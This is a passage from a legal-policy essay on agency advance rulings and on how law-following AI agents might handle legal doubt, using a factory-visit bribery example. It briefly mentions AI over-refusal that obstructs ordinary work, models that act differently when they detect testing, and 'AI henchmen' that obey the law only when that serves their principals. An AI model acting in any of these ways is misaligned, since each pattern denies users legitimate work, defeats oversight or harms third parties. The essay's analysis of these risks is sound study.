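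The letter bound only the division that wrote it, much as an FTC staff letter leaves the commissioners free to act. The court still found the withdrawal final, because nobody could appeal against it within the agency and because, under CFTC rules, the recipient "may rely" on such letters. It also classed the letter as a "license", which the Administrative Procedure Act defines to include any "form of permission". An agency must usually give a licence holder notice and a chance to correct the problem before withdrawing the licence. The court ordered the trial judge to block the shutdown while the case continued.

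Traders and academics brought that case without the university, so people who did not request a letter may still be able to defend it. The court did not give competitors a similar right to attack a favourable letter, and treated that as a separate matter of enforcement discretion.

*Clarke* is a weak precedent in some respects. The court decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win. Judge James Ho, who agreed with the result, wrote that their theory conflicted with decisions of other appeals courts and that the panel did not need to settle the question. Judge James Graves dissented because he thought the letter did not determine anyone's rights. *An Inch or a Mile* (2025) calls the ruling a road map for companies that want to challenge informal guidance, but says the change is established in only one jurisdiction so far.

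### Whether court review helps requesters

PredictIt's users had a strong complaint, because the CFTC did not explain which conditions the university had broken until March 2023, after the judges had heard the case. An agency that must defend its decisions in court is more likely to keep proper records. Court review also means the requester does not have to break the law, as the agency reads it, to find out whether the agency is right.

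The D.C. Circuit majority argued that requesters as a group would be worse off if anyone could sue over an informal letter, because staff might answer less often, take longer and spend more on each answer. Judges would also have to rule on incomplete facts, since staff usually know only what the requester told them. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* raises a similar concern about *Clarke*.

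*The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* treats granting or withdrawing a no-action letter as the same kind of decision as a prosecutor's choice not to bring a case, which courts generally refuse to review. The comparison works well for a letter that only states enforcement plans, but less well for PredictIt, because staff also set a date for closing the market. Prosecutors don't usually set a closing date for a business when they drop a case.

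The Fifth Circuit conceded that judicial review might discourage agencies from giving advice but thought the point "cuts both ways", since agencies gain legitimacy by giving reasons. There is little evidence on which effect is larger. CFTC staff evidently kept answering requests after *Clarke*. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Letter No. 25-14* (2026) concerns an interpretation the staff sent to a single requester in May 2025, and the letter's number suggests it was about their fourteenth that year. This is not evidence of how many requests they turned away or whether their letters had become more guarded.

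Both Fifth Circuit decisions relied heavily on official texts that let requesters depend on an answer, so agencies may remove that assurance to stay out of court. Stating in each answer how far people can rely on it, as ACUS advises, helps requesters but could make the answer easier to challenge. Who signs the letter can also affect whether a court will review it. In the 1971 decision that Ray cites for the danger of discouraging advice, the D.C. Circuit reviewed a letter because the head of the Wage and Hour Division had approved it.

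A requester thus tends to get both kinds of protection or neither. If an agency head answers the device maker under a rule that permits reliance, the device maker can probably hold the agency to the answer and may be able to sue if the agency withdraws it. If the device maker instead gets an SEC staff letter full of disclaimers, most courts will neither enforce the letter nor hear a challenge to its withdrawal.

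## When asking is worth its cost

Even if the device maker finds an office that will answer and knows how far it could rely on the reply, it still has to decide whether the reply is worth the money and the wait. It can compare going ahead, refraining and asking by estimating six quantities.

### A simple comparison

The values below are illustrative. Suppose the factory visit would bring the company $1,000,000 in profit, but violating the bribery statute would cost it $5,000,000 in penalties and legal fees. Asking would cost about the standard IRS fee plus 80 hours of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour.

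| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of acting | $1,000,000 |
| p | Chance that the law prohibits the act | 0.3 |
| L | Loss if it does | 5B, or $5,000,000 |
| c | Cost of asking | $100,000 |
| r | Chance of a usable answer | 0.8 |
| d | Share of B that survives the delay | 0.9 |

Going ahead is worth B − pL. The company earns its $1,000,000 profit but has a 30% chance of losing $5,000,000, so it loses $500,000 on average. Refraining is worth 0.

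If the company refrains whenever the answer is unfavourable or never comes, asking is worth r(1 − p)dB − c. The company has an 80% chance of getting a usable answer (r), a usable answer has a 70% chance of being favourable (1 − p), and 90% of the profit is still available by then (d). With a profit of $1 million (B), the company can expect $504,000 from asking, or $404,000 after paying the $100,000 cost (c).

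A smaller project brings in less, but asking about it costs the same. Asking breaks even when B is about $198,000. A $5,000 task would return only $2,520 before costs, too little to justify a request by itself. If one answer covered 40 identical tasks, they would be worth $200,000 together, just enough to justify asking.

The best choice also depends on how doubtful the law is. With B at $1,000,000 and the other figures unchanged, the company does best to go ahead without asking when p is below about 6%, and to drop the plan when p is above about 86%. Between those figures it should ask. (If no answer comes, it then picks whichever of the other two choices is better on average.)

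An answer is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. *Boon or Bane?* (Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar model to tax rulings. Suppose an investment would earn $5 million after tax on the investor's reading of the law, and an unfavourable reading would add $10 million in tax. If a ruling costs $2 million, it is worth buying in this model only when the chance of the unfavourable reading is between 40% and 60%. If the investment would earn $12 million instead, the investor would go ahead on either reading, so a ruling would not be worth buying at any price.

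### Errors, harm to others and published answers

The comparison assumes that officials always read the law correctly. Suppose instead that they mistakenly approve one in ten of the prohibited plans they rule on. If a court could still punish the company, asking would be worth about $306,000. If the answer fully protected the company, as an FEC opinion protects a political committee under the campaign finance statutes, asking would be worth about $426,000. The binding answer is worth $120,000 more because the company would sometimes profit from the mistake. If officials also rejected one in ten lawful plans, the company would lose about another $50,000.

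L also covers only what the company itself would lose. If the trip persuaded officials to buy worse insulin pumps, patients would bear most of the harm, and the company's calculation would make going ahead look better than it is.

A published answer, on the other hand, helps people who paid nothing for it. The company that asked gains nothing when others understand the law better, and it may be helping a competitor, so companies will probably ask less often than would be best for everyone. This is an argument for low fees. In the model by Diller and colleagues, an authority that cares about general welfare offers free rulings only if it values a dollar for investors at least twice as highly as a dollar for people who benefit from public spending. But the model leaves out what other taxpayers learn from a ruling, so it understates the case for charging less.

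### The risk of drawing attention

The comparison has also assumed that the authority would discover any violation. Let q be the chance that it would discover a violation if the company never asked. Going ahead is then worth B − qpL. If q is 10%, that comes to $850,000, more than twice the value of asking. On these figures, going ahead is worth more than asking whenever q is below about 40%.

A company that reasons this way is counting on not being caught. The developer of a law-following AI agent could not let the agent do the same, because it is supposed to obey the law whether or not anyone is watching. The agent would have to set q at 100%, which makes asking more attractive to it than to a company willing to risk being caught.

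A request can also draw attention to points the requester did not raise. EY's *Revenue Procedure revives significant issue rulings for certain corporate transactions* (2026) reports that the IRS has resumed ruling on single "significant issues" in some corporate transactions, for requests sent after 5 May 2026. The device maker can therefore ask about just the one spinoff condition it doubts. But the IRS may also rule on related issues, and those rulings may go against the company.

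### Givati's explanation for the rarity of requests

*Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) argues that asking for an advance ruling usually puts a taxpayer at a strategic disadvantage. The IRS issued 5,782 private letter rulings in 1981 but only 1,436 in 2007, a year in which taxpayers brought 30,869 court cases and 79,479 appeals within the agency.

Givati doubts that cost explains why taxpayers seldom request rulings, because they made little use of them even when rulings were free, until 1987. A company planning a legally uncertain transaction also needs legal advice whether or not it requests a ruling, so only the extra work counts as a cost of asking. If the device maker would have spent half of its $100,000 anyway, its break-even point falls to about $99,000.

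He then gives five strategic reasons not to ask. The simplest is that asking makes inspection certain. In 2007 the IRS audited about 1% of individual returns and 1.2% of corporate ones, so a taxpayer that filed without asking would probably never have to defend its reading of the law.

That reason doesn't apply to the largest companies, since in several industries the IRS audited all of them in 2004. But auditors can overlook a doubtful item in a long return, and requesting a ruling would point it out to them.

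Auditors who notice the item are likely to know less than the national office specialists who write rulings. Givati thinks this benefits taxpayers, because they can keep quiet about an auditor's mistake in their favour and appeal one that harms them.

The IRS may also be more generous in an audit than in a ruling, because other taxpayers never hear about the result. Lawyers and courts often cite published rulings despite the bar on using them as precedent, and the IRS has some duty to treat similar taxpayers alike. A favourable ruling could therefore cost it revenue from many other people.

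Givati's final reason is that a taxpayer may be in a stronger bargaining position after it has acted. In his example, a deal earns $100,000 before tax, and the tax is either $20,000 or $80,000. A court would choose the higher figure 80% of the time, so a taxpayer that goes to court would keep $32,000 on average. An alternative deal would leave it with $40,000.

If the taxpayer asks first and gets an adverse ruling, it switches to the alternative, and the IRS never has to defend its position in court. If the taxpayer has already completed the original deal, it can no longer switch. It keeps $20,000 if it accepts an adverse audit decision, or $32,000 on average if it appeals, so it will appeal. If the IRS fears that the case would set a bad precedent, it may concede.

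This is the least convincing of the five reasons. In the example, the IRS would win four times out of five, so it has little reason to concede. The taxpayer would also gain only $12,000 on average from litigation, which would pay for 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour.

Givati also considers two advantages of asking. A ruling removes the risk of a penalty, but a taxpayer who adopts a reasonable reading of an unclear law rarely faces one. The IRS also has a reason to approve a deal if the taxpayer could switch to one that produces less tax, but few taxpayers are in that position. He concludes that the disadvantages usually outweigh both advantages, except in transactions where a mistake would be very costly, such as spinoffs, where shareholders might sue the managers over the tax. In 2007, the IRS issued 123 rulings on spinoffs and certain transactions by private foundations.

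### How well the explanation holds up

Givati's figures show that rulings were rare but do not test his explanation for why. In his data, the number of rulings stayed roughly level from 1993 to 2006, although the corporate audit rate fell from 2.6% in 1997 to 1.2% in 2007. If fear of inspection were the main deterrent, requests should have become rarer as audits did. The comparison with appeals is also loose, because many appeals probably concern records or valuations that no ruling could have settled in advance.

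Later theory supports part of Givati's argument about attention. Diller and colleagues extend their model to include the chance that auditors miss the doubtful item. Suppose that chance is 40%, an unfavourable reading has a 60% chance and would add $10 million in tax, and the investor would go ahead on either reading. Asking then costs the investor $2.4 million on average, so it would refuse even a free ruling. An investor who would otherwise have dropped the project loses nothing from closer inspection, because without a ruling there would be no transaction to inspect. The argument therefore applies to people who would go ahead anyway, and hardly at all to an AI agent that would otherwise refrain.

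In the same model, an authority trying to maximise revenue will offer affordable rulings if they help it detect doubtful items or save on audits. The risk of detection that puts some taxpayers off asking is therefore one reason for an authority to charge less. The model describes the IRS imperfectly, though, because Congress told the agency to base its fees on the time and difficulty of requests.

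*How Much to Pay for Tax Certainty?* (Chen, Hieber and Sureth-Sloane, 2022) adds risk-averse investors to the analysis. In its model, rulings encourage risky investment, and a tax authority may sometimes do best to charge nothing for them or even pay companies to ask. The model predicts that companies with low or high risk aversion will pay the most for a ruling, and those with moderate risk aversion the least. But it assumes that a ruling removes all doubt about the tax, and it leaves out the extra scrutiny that Givati emphasises. Chen and colleagues call for empirical tests of their predictions.

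The evidence on whether companies find asking worthwhile is mixed. According to Diller and colleagues, Beck and Lisowsky (2014) found that companies with moderate exposure to uncertain taxes were more likely to join a voluntary IRS programme of real-time audits, so some companies accept scrutiny in return for certainty. Journalists also published 548 leaked tax rulings that Luxembourg had approved, covering more than 350 companies. Companies evidently ask readily when they expect a favourable answer and the investment makes little sense without one. But International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors are now avoiding rulings as disclosure rules expand.

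Givati's reasons have different weights outside tax. Avoiding penalties matters much more to a company that might be bribing an official than to a taxpayer, which should make the company more willing to ask the Justice Department. But the fear of handing evidence to prosecutors discourages it from asking.

### Withdrawn requests and the published record

Selective asking, in which requesters withdraw before an unfavourable answer, makes it harder for everyone else to estimate p. The IRS told Givati that it received an average of 1,652 ruling requests a year from 2002 to 2006, excluding technical requests about accounting methods and periods. On average, it published 1,332 rulings a year, and requesters withdrew the other 320 requests, or about 19%.

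If every withdrawn request was heading for refusal and every published ruling was favourable, readers of the rulings would see no refusals, even though officials had been ready to refuse almost one request in five. The real distortion is smaller because some companies withdrew for other reasons, such as a deal falling through, and the IRS does issue some adverse rulings.

Even a smaller distortion could mislead an AI agent that learned from the published letters. It might put p at 5% and go ahead with the $1,000,000 plan, expecting an average gain of $750,000. If p were actually 20%, the average gain would be zero.

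The record also leaves out the many people who never ask. If Givati is right, people who expect to escape notice don't ask, so the rulings mostly concern people who have a lot to lose or who would otherwise have refrained from acting. Their chances of approval may be higher or lower than those of someone who never considered asking, and nobody can tell which from the rulings.

Some of the missing information does become public. The IRS may publish its conclusions in a general ruling after a requester withdraws. Its memorandum to the auditors may also become public if it goes beyond the bare facts of the withdrawal. The FEC avoids much of the problem by publishing each request, so outsiders can see the question even if the FEC never issues an opinion.

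### Acting without an answer

A company that is willing to ask still needs a rule, either lenity or restraint, for when it is waiting for an answer, is refused one, or has a question too small to send.

With the illustrative figures, going ahead with a $5,000 task loses $2,500 on average if p is 30% but gains $2,500 if p is 10%. The agent breaks even when p equals B/L, or 20%. An agent that refused every doubtful task would give up many worthwhile ones, but one that went ahead whenever p was below 20% would sometimes break the law. This is more serious at scale. If 1,000 bookings raise the same legal question and p is 10%, the agent has a 10% chance of breaking the law in all 1,000, rather than breaking it in about 100.

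What a company can learn from a refusal to answer depends on the reason for it. If the IRS declines because it is short of staff, the company has learned nothing about the law and should leave p unchanged. If the Antitrust Division reads a full file and then declines to state its intentions, officials may have seen a problem, and the company should probably raise p.

Even a successful request can leave the requester to resolve part of the question itself. Under the IRS (2026) rules for single-issue requests, the answer may depend on a related question that the agency will not rule on. The taxpayer must then state what it believes the answer to that related question is.

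While its request is pending, the device maker could use an early hint from officials to decide whether to keep preparing its spinoff. The hint would not replace the ruling, because under the IRS procedure a taxpayer cannot cite an informal opinion to seek relief if the agency later changes its view retroactively.

A tax return may also fall due before the ruling arrives. A taxpayer who files in the meantime must tell the office handling the request and identify the pending request on the return. This alerts the auditors and helps keep them from acting too early. The taxpayer acts on its own reading but gives up the chance of going unnoticed. In other settings, an AI agent could likewise record which reading it chose and tell its principal that the question was still open.

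Waiting is legally safest, but it can eliminate the entire benefit. If the health officials can travel only this month, d may fall to zero, and the company would pay for an answer it could not use. With the illustrative figures, asking is no longer worthwhile once d falls below about 18%.

The company can preserve more of the benefit by taking steps it can undo, such as reserving refundable flights and hotel rooms. If this raised d from 90% to 100%, asking would be worth $56,000 more, so the company could reasonably pay up to that much for flexible bookings. But some steps only look reversible. Because the bribery statute also covers offers, the company might break it just by promising the officials a day of sightseeing, even if it later cancelled.

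Going ahead with only part of the plan may be better still. Suppose that dropping the sightseeing reduces the profit by a fifth and cuts p to 5%. The trip would then be worth $550,000 on average, more than asking about the full version, and the company could ask about sightseeing before the next visit. This works only if the company has correctly identified the doubtful part. If the problem is that the officials choose which devices their ministry buys, dropping the sightseeing would reduce the risk much less. The company would then have to ask about the flights and hotel as well, or not bring the officials.

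## Whether an AI agent or its developer could ask

The leading proposal for law-following AI explains why agents should refuse illegal orders, but not how they should act when it is unclear what the law forbids.

### How a law-following agent would read the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that reliably meet them. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The case is strongest for AI agents used by governments, partly because immunity doctrines often protect officials from lawsuits afterward. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when private companies should face the same requirement, so they might not apply it to the device maker's travel agent.

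An earlier online version, *Law-Following AI* (2025), states that an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that it judges may be illegal. Among the questions it leaves for further research are how much risk the agent may take and how the agent should decide whether an act is likely to break the law.

The agent could study the legal materials and trust its own judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues object that this might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that agents ready to act on such conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order. The agent might also conclude that the law does not settle the question. Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether the agent had tried in good faith to read the law or had only rationalised what its principal wanted.

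Alternatively, the agent could predict how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing because most people already accept that courts settle what the law means. But courts are unlikely ever to hear cases about many of the rules that bind the executive branch. An agent might also predict that it would win because it could hide evidence, intimidate a juror or obtain a pardon, none of which would make the act legal. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest restricting what the agent may consider, much as federal judges restrict themselves when predicting how a state's highest court would read state law. Those judges may study the state court's past decisions but may not assume that one of its justices will take a bribe.

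The travel agent would have little to base a prediction on, because companies usually settle foreign bribery cases and few judges have ruled on hospitality. A prediction would also give the agent only a probability, so if it estimated a 30% chance of a violation, someone would still have to tell it whether to go ahead.

Neither method involves asking the authority that enforces the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult human lawyers in hard cases, but think that doing so for every legal question would make agents far less efficient. They hope that specialist "AI lawyers" will eventually give good advice at the speed agents work. However, advice from a human or AI lawyer would not bind the Justice Department.

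More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge, England, in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) repeats the advice about human lawyers and discusses at length how AI systems might predict judgments and explain their legal conclusions, but its discussion of legal reasoning does not consider asking an official. One reason it gives for guiding AI by law rather than morality is that the law has established ways to resolve disputes about its meaning. An advance ruling is a modest example of such a process.

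Little other published work seems to take up the idea. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, comes close by predicting that AI agents will become "consumers of law" that use legal instruments and institutions for their own tasks. An agent doing market research might buy data under a contract and sue if the seller fails to deliver. Requesting an advance ruling would be another such use, but Kolt's examples concern contracts and courts.

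### Who could make the request

The existing procedures are written for requests from a person or an organisation. The table shows how their rules apply to an AI agent, to the company that uses it, and to a developer that wants to know what its customers' agents may do.

| Procedure | AI agent, for itself | Company using the agent | Developer, about its customers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department opinion on foreign bribery | No, only US persons and businesses or issuers may ask | Yes, about its own planned transaction | No, unless it is a party to the transaction |
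| IRS private letter ruling | No, it is not a taxpayer | Yes, about its own tax | No |
| SEC no-action letter | Probably not | Yes, if it names everyone involved | Doubtful, because staff reject hypothetical questions and unnamed people |
| FEC advisory opinion | No, but it might submit a request for someone else | Yes, about its own planned activity | No, the rules exclude questions about third parties |

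The FEC entries depend on 11 CFR 112.1, which lets an "authorized agent" submit a request if it discloses whom it represents. An AI agent could fill in the form, but it is doubtful that it would count as an authorised agent. Kolt's earlier article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent under the common law. The trade outlet Forkast reports that on 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit classed AI agents as tools, not persons, under the federal computer-crime statute. Such a ruling gives agencies little reason to accept software as a requester, though it would not decide who may write to the FEC or the Justice Department.

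Certification is a more practical obstacle. The Justice Department and the IRS both want an officer of the company to vouch for the facts, so that someone will face consequences if the account is false. An AI agent has no career to lose and cannot be jailed, so its signature would add nothing to the company's promise.

O'Keefe and colleagues would treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights or legal personality. On that model, the travel agent would have a duty not to bribe anyone but no right to ask what the duty covers. Some participants in the Cambridge workshop thought duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing might require that the agent have a lawyer and an appeal. A right to ask about a duty would be a similar protection, though the agent hardly needs it while its principal can ask.

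*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes a more radical change, a legal entity called an "A-corp" that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. If the law recognised an A-corp as a US business, the A-corp might qualify to ask the Justice Department for an opinion on foreign bribery. An officer would still have to certify the facts, and a company run entirely by software might not employ a human who knows them.

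The device maker faces none of these problems. It has real guests and a real itinerary, and it can send the request under its own name whether an employee or an AI agent makes the bookings. But the officer who signs the request must check anything the agent drafted. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a New York lawyer whom a judge fined $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The company could lose the protection it was asking for if its request to the Justice Department contained an invented detail.

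If an outside travel company runs the agent, that company knows how the agent picks and pays for hotels, while the device maker knows why it invited these officials. The two companies would do better to ask together, since an opinion on foreign bribery does not protect a business partner that did not join the request.

The agent's developer is in the weakest position, because it wants to ask about trips that its customers have not planned yet. But it can ask about its own conduct. A developer whose agent introduces companies to investors for a fee might ask SEC staff whether the developer must register as a broker. Upstart could request its letters because it ran the lending model itself. When the question is about customers' conduct, the developer could help its first customer in a new field ask about an actual transaction. Only that customer would get the protection, but the developer would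 learn how officials reasoned.

### The factory visit from start to finish

Suppose the device maker's sales director tells the agent to arrange for six officials from a foreign health ministry to visit the factory twelve weeks from now. The company will pay for their flights, five nights in a hotel and a day of sightseeing. The agent can read the travel system, the staff calendar and the customer database.

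The agent first has to notice that the order raises a legal question. The guests' email addresses show that they work for a government, the calendar includes a full day with no business purpose, and the customer database lists the ministry as a buyer of insulin pumps. None of these facts would stand out in an ordinary booking, so an agent that looked only at dates and prices would miss the problem.

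The agent then pauses the steps that could themselves be violations. It may hold refundable seats, but it doesn't send the officials an itinerary, because an offer, like a payment, can violate the bribery statute. It tells the sales director which steps it has paused and why, so that nobody assumes the trip is confirmed.

Next, it searches the Justice Department's published opinions. The two visits the Department approved in 2007 are the closest matches, and the agent lists how the planned trip differs from them. It marks which facts it has confirmed from company records and which it has assumed. The database might show that the ministry is a customer, for instance, but not who chose the six guests.

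The agent sends its findings to the company's lawyers, along with a draft request to the Justice Department. A useful report would take about two pages to state the strongest argument on each side and describe the alternatives, such as dropping the sightseeing or paying only for the hotel. The draft would leave a blank wherever the agent lacks a fact, because a plausible guess is more dangerous than a blank. The lawyers would then fill in the blanks, which also shortens the wait for an answer because the request is complete.

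A lawyer now decides what to do. The sales director tells her that he suggested two of the guests, a fact the agent could not have found in any record. She asks the ministry to choose all six itself and cuts the sightseeing to one afternoon. She still has doubts about paying for the flights, and the company expects to host similar visits every year, so she sends the request. An officer checks the facts and certifies them.

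Suppose the Department replies seven weeks later that it does not currently intend to act. The agent then checks that each fact the reply relied on is still true before every booking and again before departure.

| Fact the Department relied on | What the agent can check | What a person has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry chose the guests | Names match the ministry's letter | Nobody at the company suggested names |
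| The guests have no purchase from the company to decide | Customer database and public tender notices | Sales staff know of no planned purchase |
| The company pays airlines and hotels directly | Payment records | Nobody has promised the guests cash |
| Sightseeing lasts one afternoon | Itinerary and tour booking | The hosts will not add outings |
| No relatives travel | Passenger and room lists | No employee has invited any |

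The right-hand column matters because a booking system records only part of what happens on a trip. The agent cannot see what the hosts order at dinner, but it can send them the list before the guests arrive and ask them to report any change.

Three days before departure, one official asks to bring his wife and offers to pay her fare. The agent should not decide that this is close enough to the approved plan, because she would still share a hotel room the company is paying for, and the approved request said no relatives would come. The agent refers the question to the lawyer, who tells the official no.

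*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could run such checks more formally. It proposes a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, and machine-readable legal instruments that test the agent's acts against the law in force at the time. An instrument could hold the terms of an official opinion and stop the agent when the trip no longer matched them. It could not have settled the original question about the flights, because someone has to decide what a statute means before writing it into an instrument.

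### Confidentiality and the right not to ask

The travel agent could itself have emailed the Justice Department, but that would have seriously breached the company's trust by revealing its plans and customers to prosecutors. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) looks to agency and fiduciary law for guidance on such situations. An assistant that followed those principles would act only within the authority its user had given it. Permission to book travel would not authorize it to contact prosecutors, and it would ask the user when in doubt.

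Even the agent's internal warning carries some risk, because investigators could later demand it, and it would show that the company knew about the problem. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so a report sent only to the company's lawyers is more likely to stay private than a note in a shared travel log. But privilege does not protect the underlying facts, and a court might find that the company gave up confidentiality if the agent's provider could read the report.

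This gives some companies a reason to prefer an agent that never raises doubts. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals and obey the law only where that serves the principals' interests. The online version of their article warns that such agents may find a market. An agent that overlooks legal problems would suit some of the same customers and be easier to sell. Developers who add legal warnings may therefore lose business to those who don't, unless regulators or insurers require such warnings.

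The company also has a right not to ask, and can instead cancel the trip, change it or rely on its own lawyers. The case is harder if the company decides to go ahead with the full day of sightseeing. If the lawyer explains in writing why she thinks the trip is lawful, the agent has good reason to defer to her, since she knows more about the facts and is accountable for her advice. If the sales director merely repeats the order, the agent learns nothing new about the law.

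A law-following agent could then refuse to make the booking without telling anyone outside the company. Refusing keeps the agent out of a possible violation and leaves the company free to book the trip another way. Reporting the company would take away a choice the law gives it, because of a doubt that might be mistaken.

### Whether the agent's reliance counts as the company's

Most of the protections described earlier apply only to someone who relied on an official answer in good faith. In the factory example, the lawyer read the Department's reply and told the agent to follow it. A court should have little difficulty treating that as the company's own reliance, as it would if the company had set its payroll software to follow a Labor Department letter.

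The position is less clear if no human reads the answer. Suppose an agent handles contributions for the device maker's political committee. It finds an FEC opinion that another committee obtained on a payment app, judges the two cases materially the same, and starts accepting contributions through the app. Nobody at the device maker's committee knew the opinion existed, so it is doubtful whether that committee relied on it.

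The committee could argue that it relied on the opinion through a standing instruction to follow published FEC advice. The argument is stronger if someone wrote that instruction down before the contributions began. The argument also fits how US law treats harm caused by AI agents. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the people and companies behind an AI agent are generally accountable for it, and a California statute now stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If the committee is responsible for the agent's mistakes, it seems fair to also give it credit for the agent's careful compliance.

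A court could hold companies responsible for their agents without also allowing them a reliance defence. Holding them responsible protects victims, who would otherwise have nobody to sue. A reliance defence takes a remedy away from someone, so a judge might require evidence that a person tried to obey the law.

Making AI agents legal actors, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, could complicate the defence. If the law treated the act and the reliance as the agent's own, the committee might have to show separately why it deserved the same protection.

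Reliance is also partly a mental state, and people disagree about whether software has any. Most participants at the Cambridge workshop favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, the view that a system has whatever mental state best explains its behaviour. On this view, the agent relied on the opinion if it would have acted differently without it. The committee could test this, as it could not with a human employee, by running the same agent 100 times with the opinion in its sources and 100 times without. If the agent accepted the contributions 95 times in the first set and 5 times in the second, the opinion clearly made the difference. The committee would need to have kept the original version of the model and its instructions.

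The agent's records can also hurt the company. Suppose the customer database shows that one of the six officials sits on a purchasing committee, but the request to the Justice Department leaves this out because the certifying officer didn't know. The law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties. A prosecutor could argue that the same applies to what its agent has read, so its disclosure was incomplete. The company can reduce this risk by having the agent check the final request against its records before the officer signs.

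### Whether models notice legal doubt

The factory example assumes that the agent will recognise an unsettled question, judge how doubtful it is and stop to ask. The evidence that AI models can answer legal questions is stronger than the evidence that they behave this way while doing other work.

Models have improved quickly at legal tasks. The workshop proceedings report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, whereas OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Law exams usually reward students for spotting where the law is unclear, so these grades suggest that a capable model can recognise legal doubt when asked to look for it. The travel agent, however, has been told only to arrange a visit, not to look for legal doubt.

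Tests with one correct answer show even less about when a model is unsure. A model that scores 80% may be as confident about the questions it gets wrong as about those it gets right, and the ones it gets wrong are those it most needs to ask an authority about.

Kolt and colleagues call the evaluation of AI systems' legal behaviour a "nascent research area". Several benchmarks cover narrow fields, such as the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act. They suggest that future tests could examine whether and how a system asks if its planned actions are legal, whether it identifies the legally relevant facts, and how often it asks its user for clarification. These are close to the skills the travel agent needs. They add that the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single successful trial is weak evidence of how it will usually behave. Some models can also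 recognise when they are being tested, so an agent that stops to ask in a test may not do so at work.

Developers' instructions are also weak evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI tells its models to comply with applicable laws, and that Anthropic has trained its model Claude on principles that discourage illegal activity. In 2025, they found it unclear how well the resulting systems followed the law or reasoned about their legal obligations.

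Some researchers are trying to make models interpret unclear rules more consistently. Kolt and colleagues describe a 2025 study by He and others that applied legal canons of interpretation to the written principles used to train AI models. Canons could make agents more predictable, but would not necessarily make agents ask more often. A canon such as lenity settles how to read an unclear rule, so an agent that applied it immediately would have no doubt left to report.

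Models may also share human habits of judgment that matter in hospitality cases. The proceedings describe research by the law professor Yonathan Arbel in which language models judging whether someone acted reasonably, like human jurors, gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. An agent with this habit might consider a lavish trip reasonable because the device maker's competitors offer such trips, but a prosecutor could see the same fact as evidence of widespread bribery.

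A better test would use questions that officials later answered. The FEC publishes requests before it decides them, so researchers could show an agent each new request and record its estimate of the chance of an unfavourable answer. If the agent estimated 30% for each of 200 requests, about 60 of the answers should be unfavourable. Researchers would have to use recent requests, because a model may have seen older answers in its training data. They could then hide the same facts inside ordinary tasks and count how often the agent stopped.

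They would also have to count false alarms. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 bookings a year, of which 20 raise a real legal doubt. If it flags 90% of those 20 and 2% of the rest, the lawyers receive about 218 reports, of which only 18 raise a real doubt. The lawyers might stop reading the reports after a few months. Real error rates could be much higher. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model that refused between 85% and 99% of prohibited requests in various tests but complied with only 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. Those tests measured compliance with OpenAI's content rules, not the law, but they show how a cautious system can obstruct ordinary work.

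### One request for many agents

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by settling common questions before it releases an agent. If 200 of its customers planned similar factory visits, asking separately would cost them $20 million in total, at the earlier illustrative cost of $100,000 a request. A single request from the developer would cost $500 per customer, and no customer would have to explain its own plans to prosecutors.

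The developer has to choose a reading of the law in any case. As the workshop proceedings point out, someone must decide whether a law-following agent should follow a statute's literal wording or its purpose, and must then accept the "automatic, large-scale execution" of that choice. Kolt and colleagues argue that rules from legitimate public institutions are a better basis for AI behaviour than specifications companies write for themselves. By the same reasoning, an official reading of the bribery statute is better than one the developer chose privately. The argument is weaker for an informal staff letter, which no legislature voted on and no court has reviewed.

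Under existing procedures, agencies would mostly reject a request from an AI agent or its developer. They could change this for some subjects by ruling on a described category of conduct, with conditions that each customer would have to meet. There would still be serious objections to letting a developer ask on behalf of all its customers.

Customers would lose some control over their legal position. A device maker with a good argument for paying for flights might never be able to make it, because the developer had already received an unfavourable answer and built it into the agent. The developer might also have described the visits badly, or accepted a strict answer to protect its reputation. The developer could let a customer's lawyer override the agent on doubtful questions by giving written reasons, but dishonest customers would use the override too, so the developer would need to withhold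 it where the possible harm is severe.

An official mistake would also spread to every agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this worry about courts, where one judge's unusual reading could change the conduct of all law-following agents. Kolt similarly warns that legal doctrine could become "centralized and brittle". If 200 companies consult different lawyers instead, some will misread the statute, but others will act on better readings and may show that the stricter view was unnecessary.

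Courts may also get fewer chances to correct the mistake. The dispute over paid time off reached the Supreme Court only because Harris County ignored the Labor Department's letter. If every county had used payroll agents that followed the letter, it would probably never have arisen. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. If agents obeyed every official answer, courts would lose one source of test cases, so customers would need another way to challenge an answer they thought was wrong.

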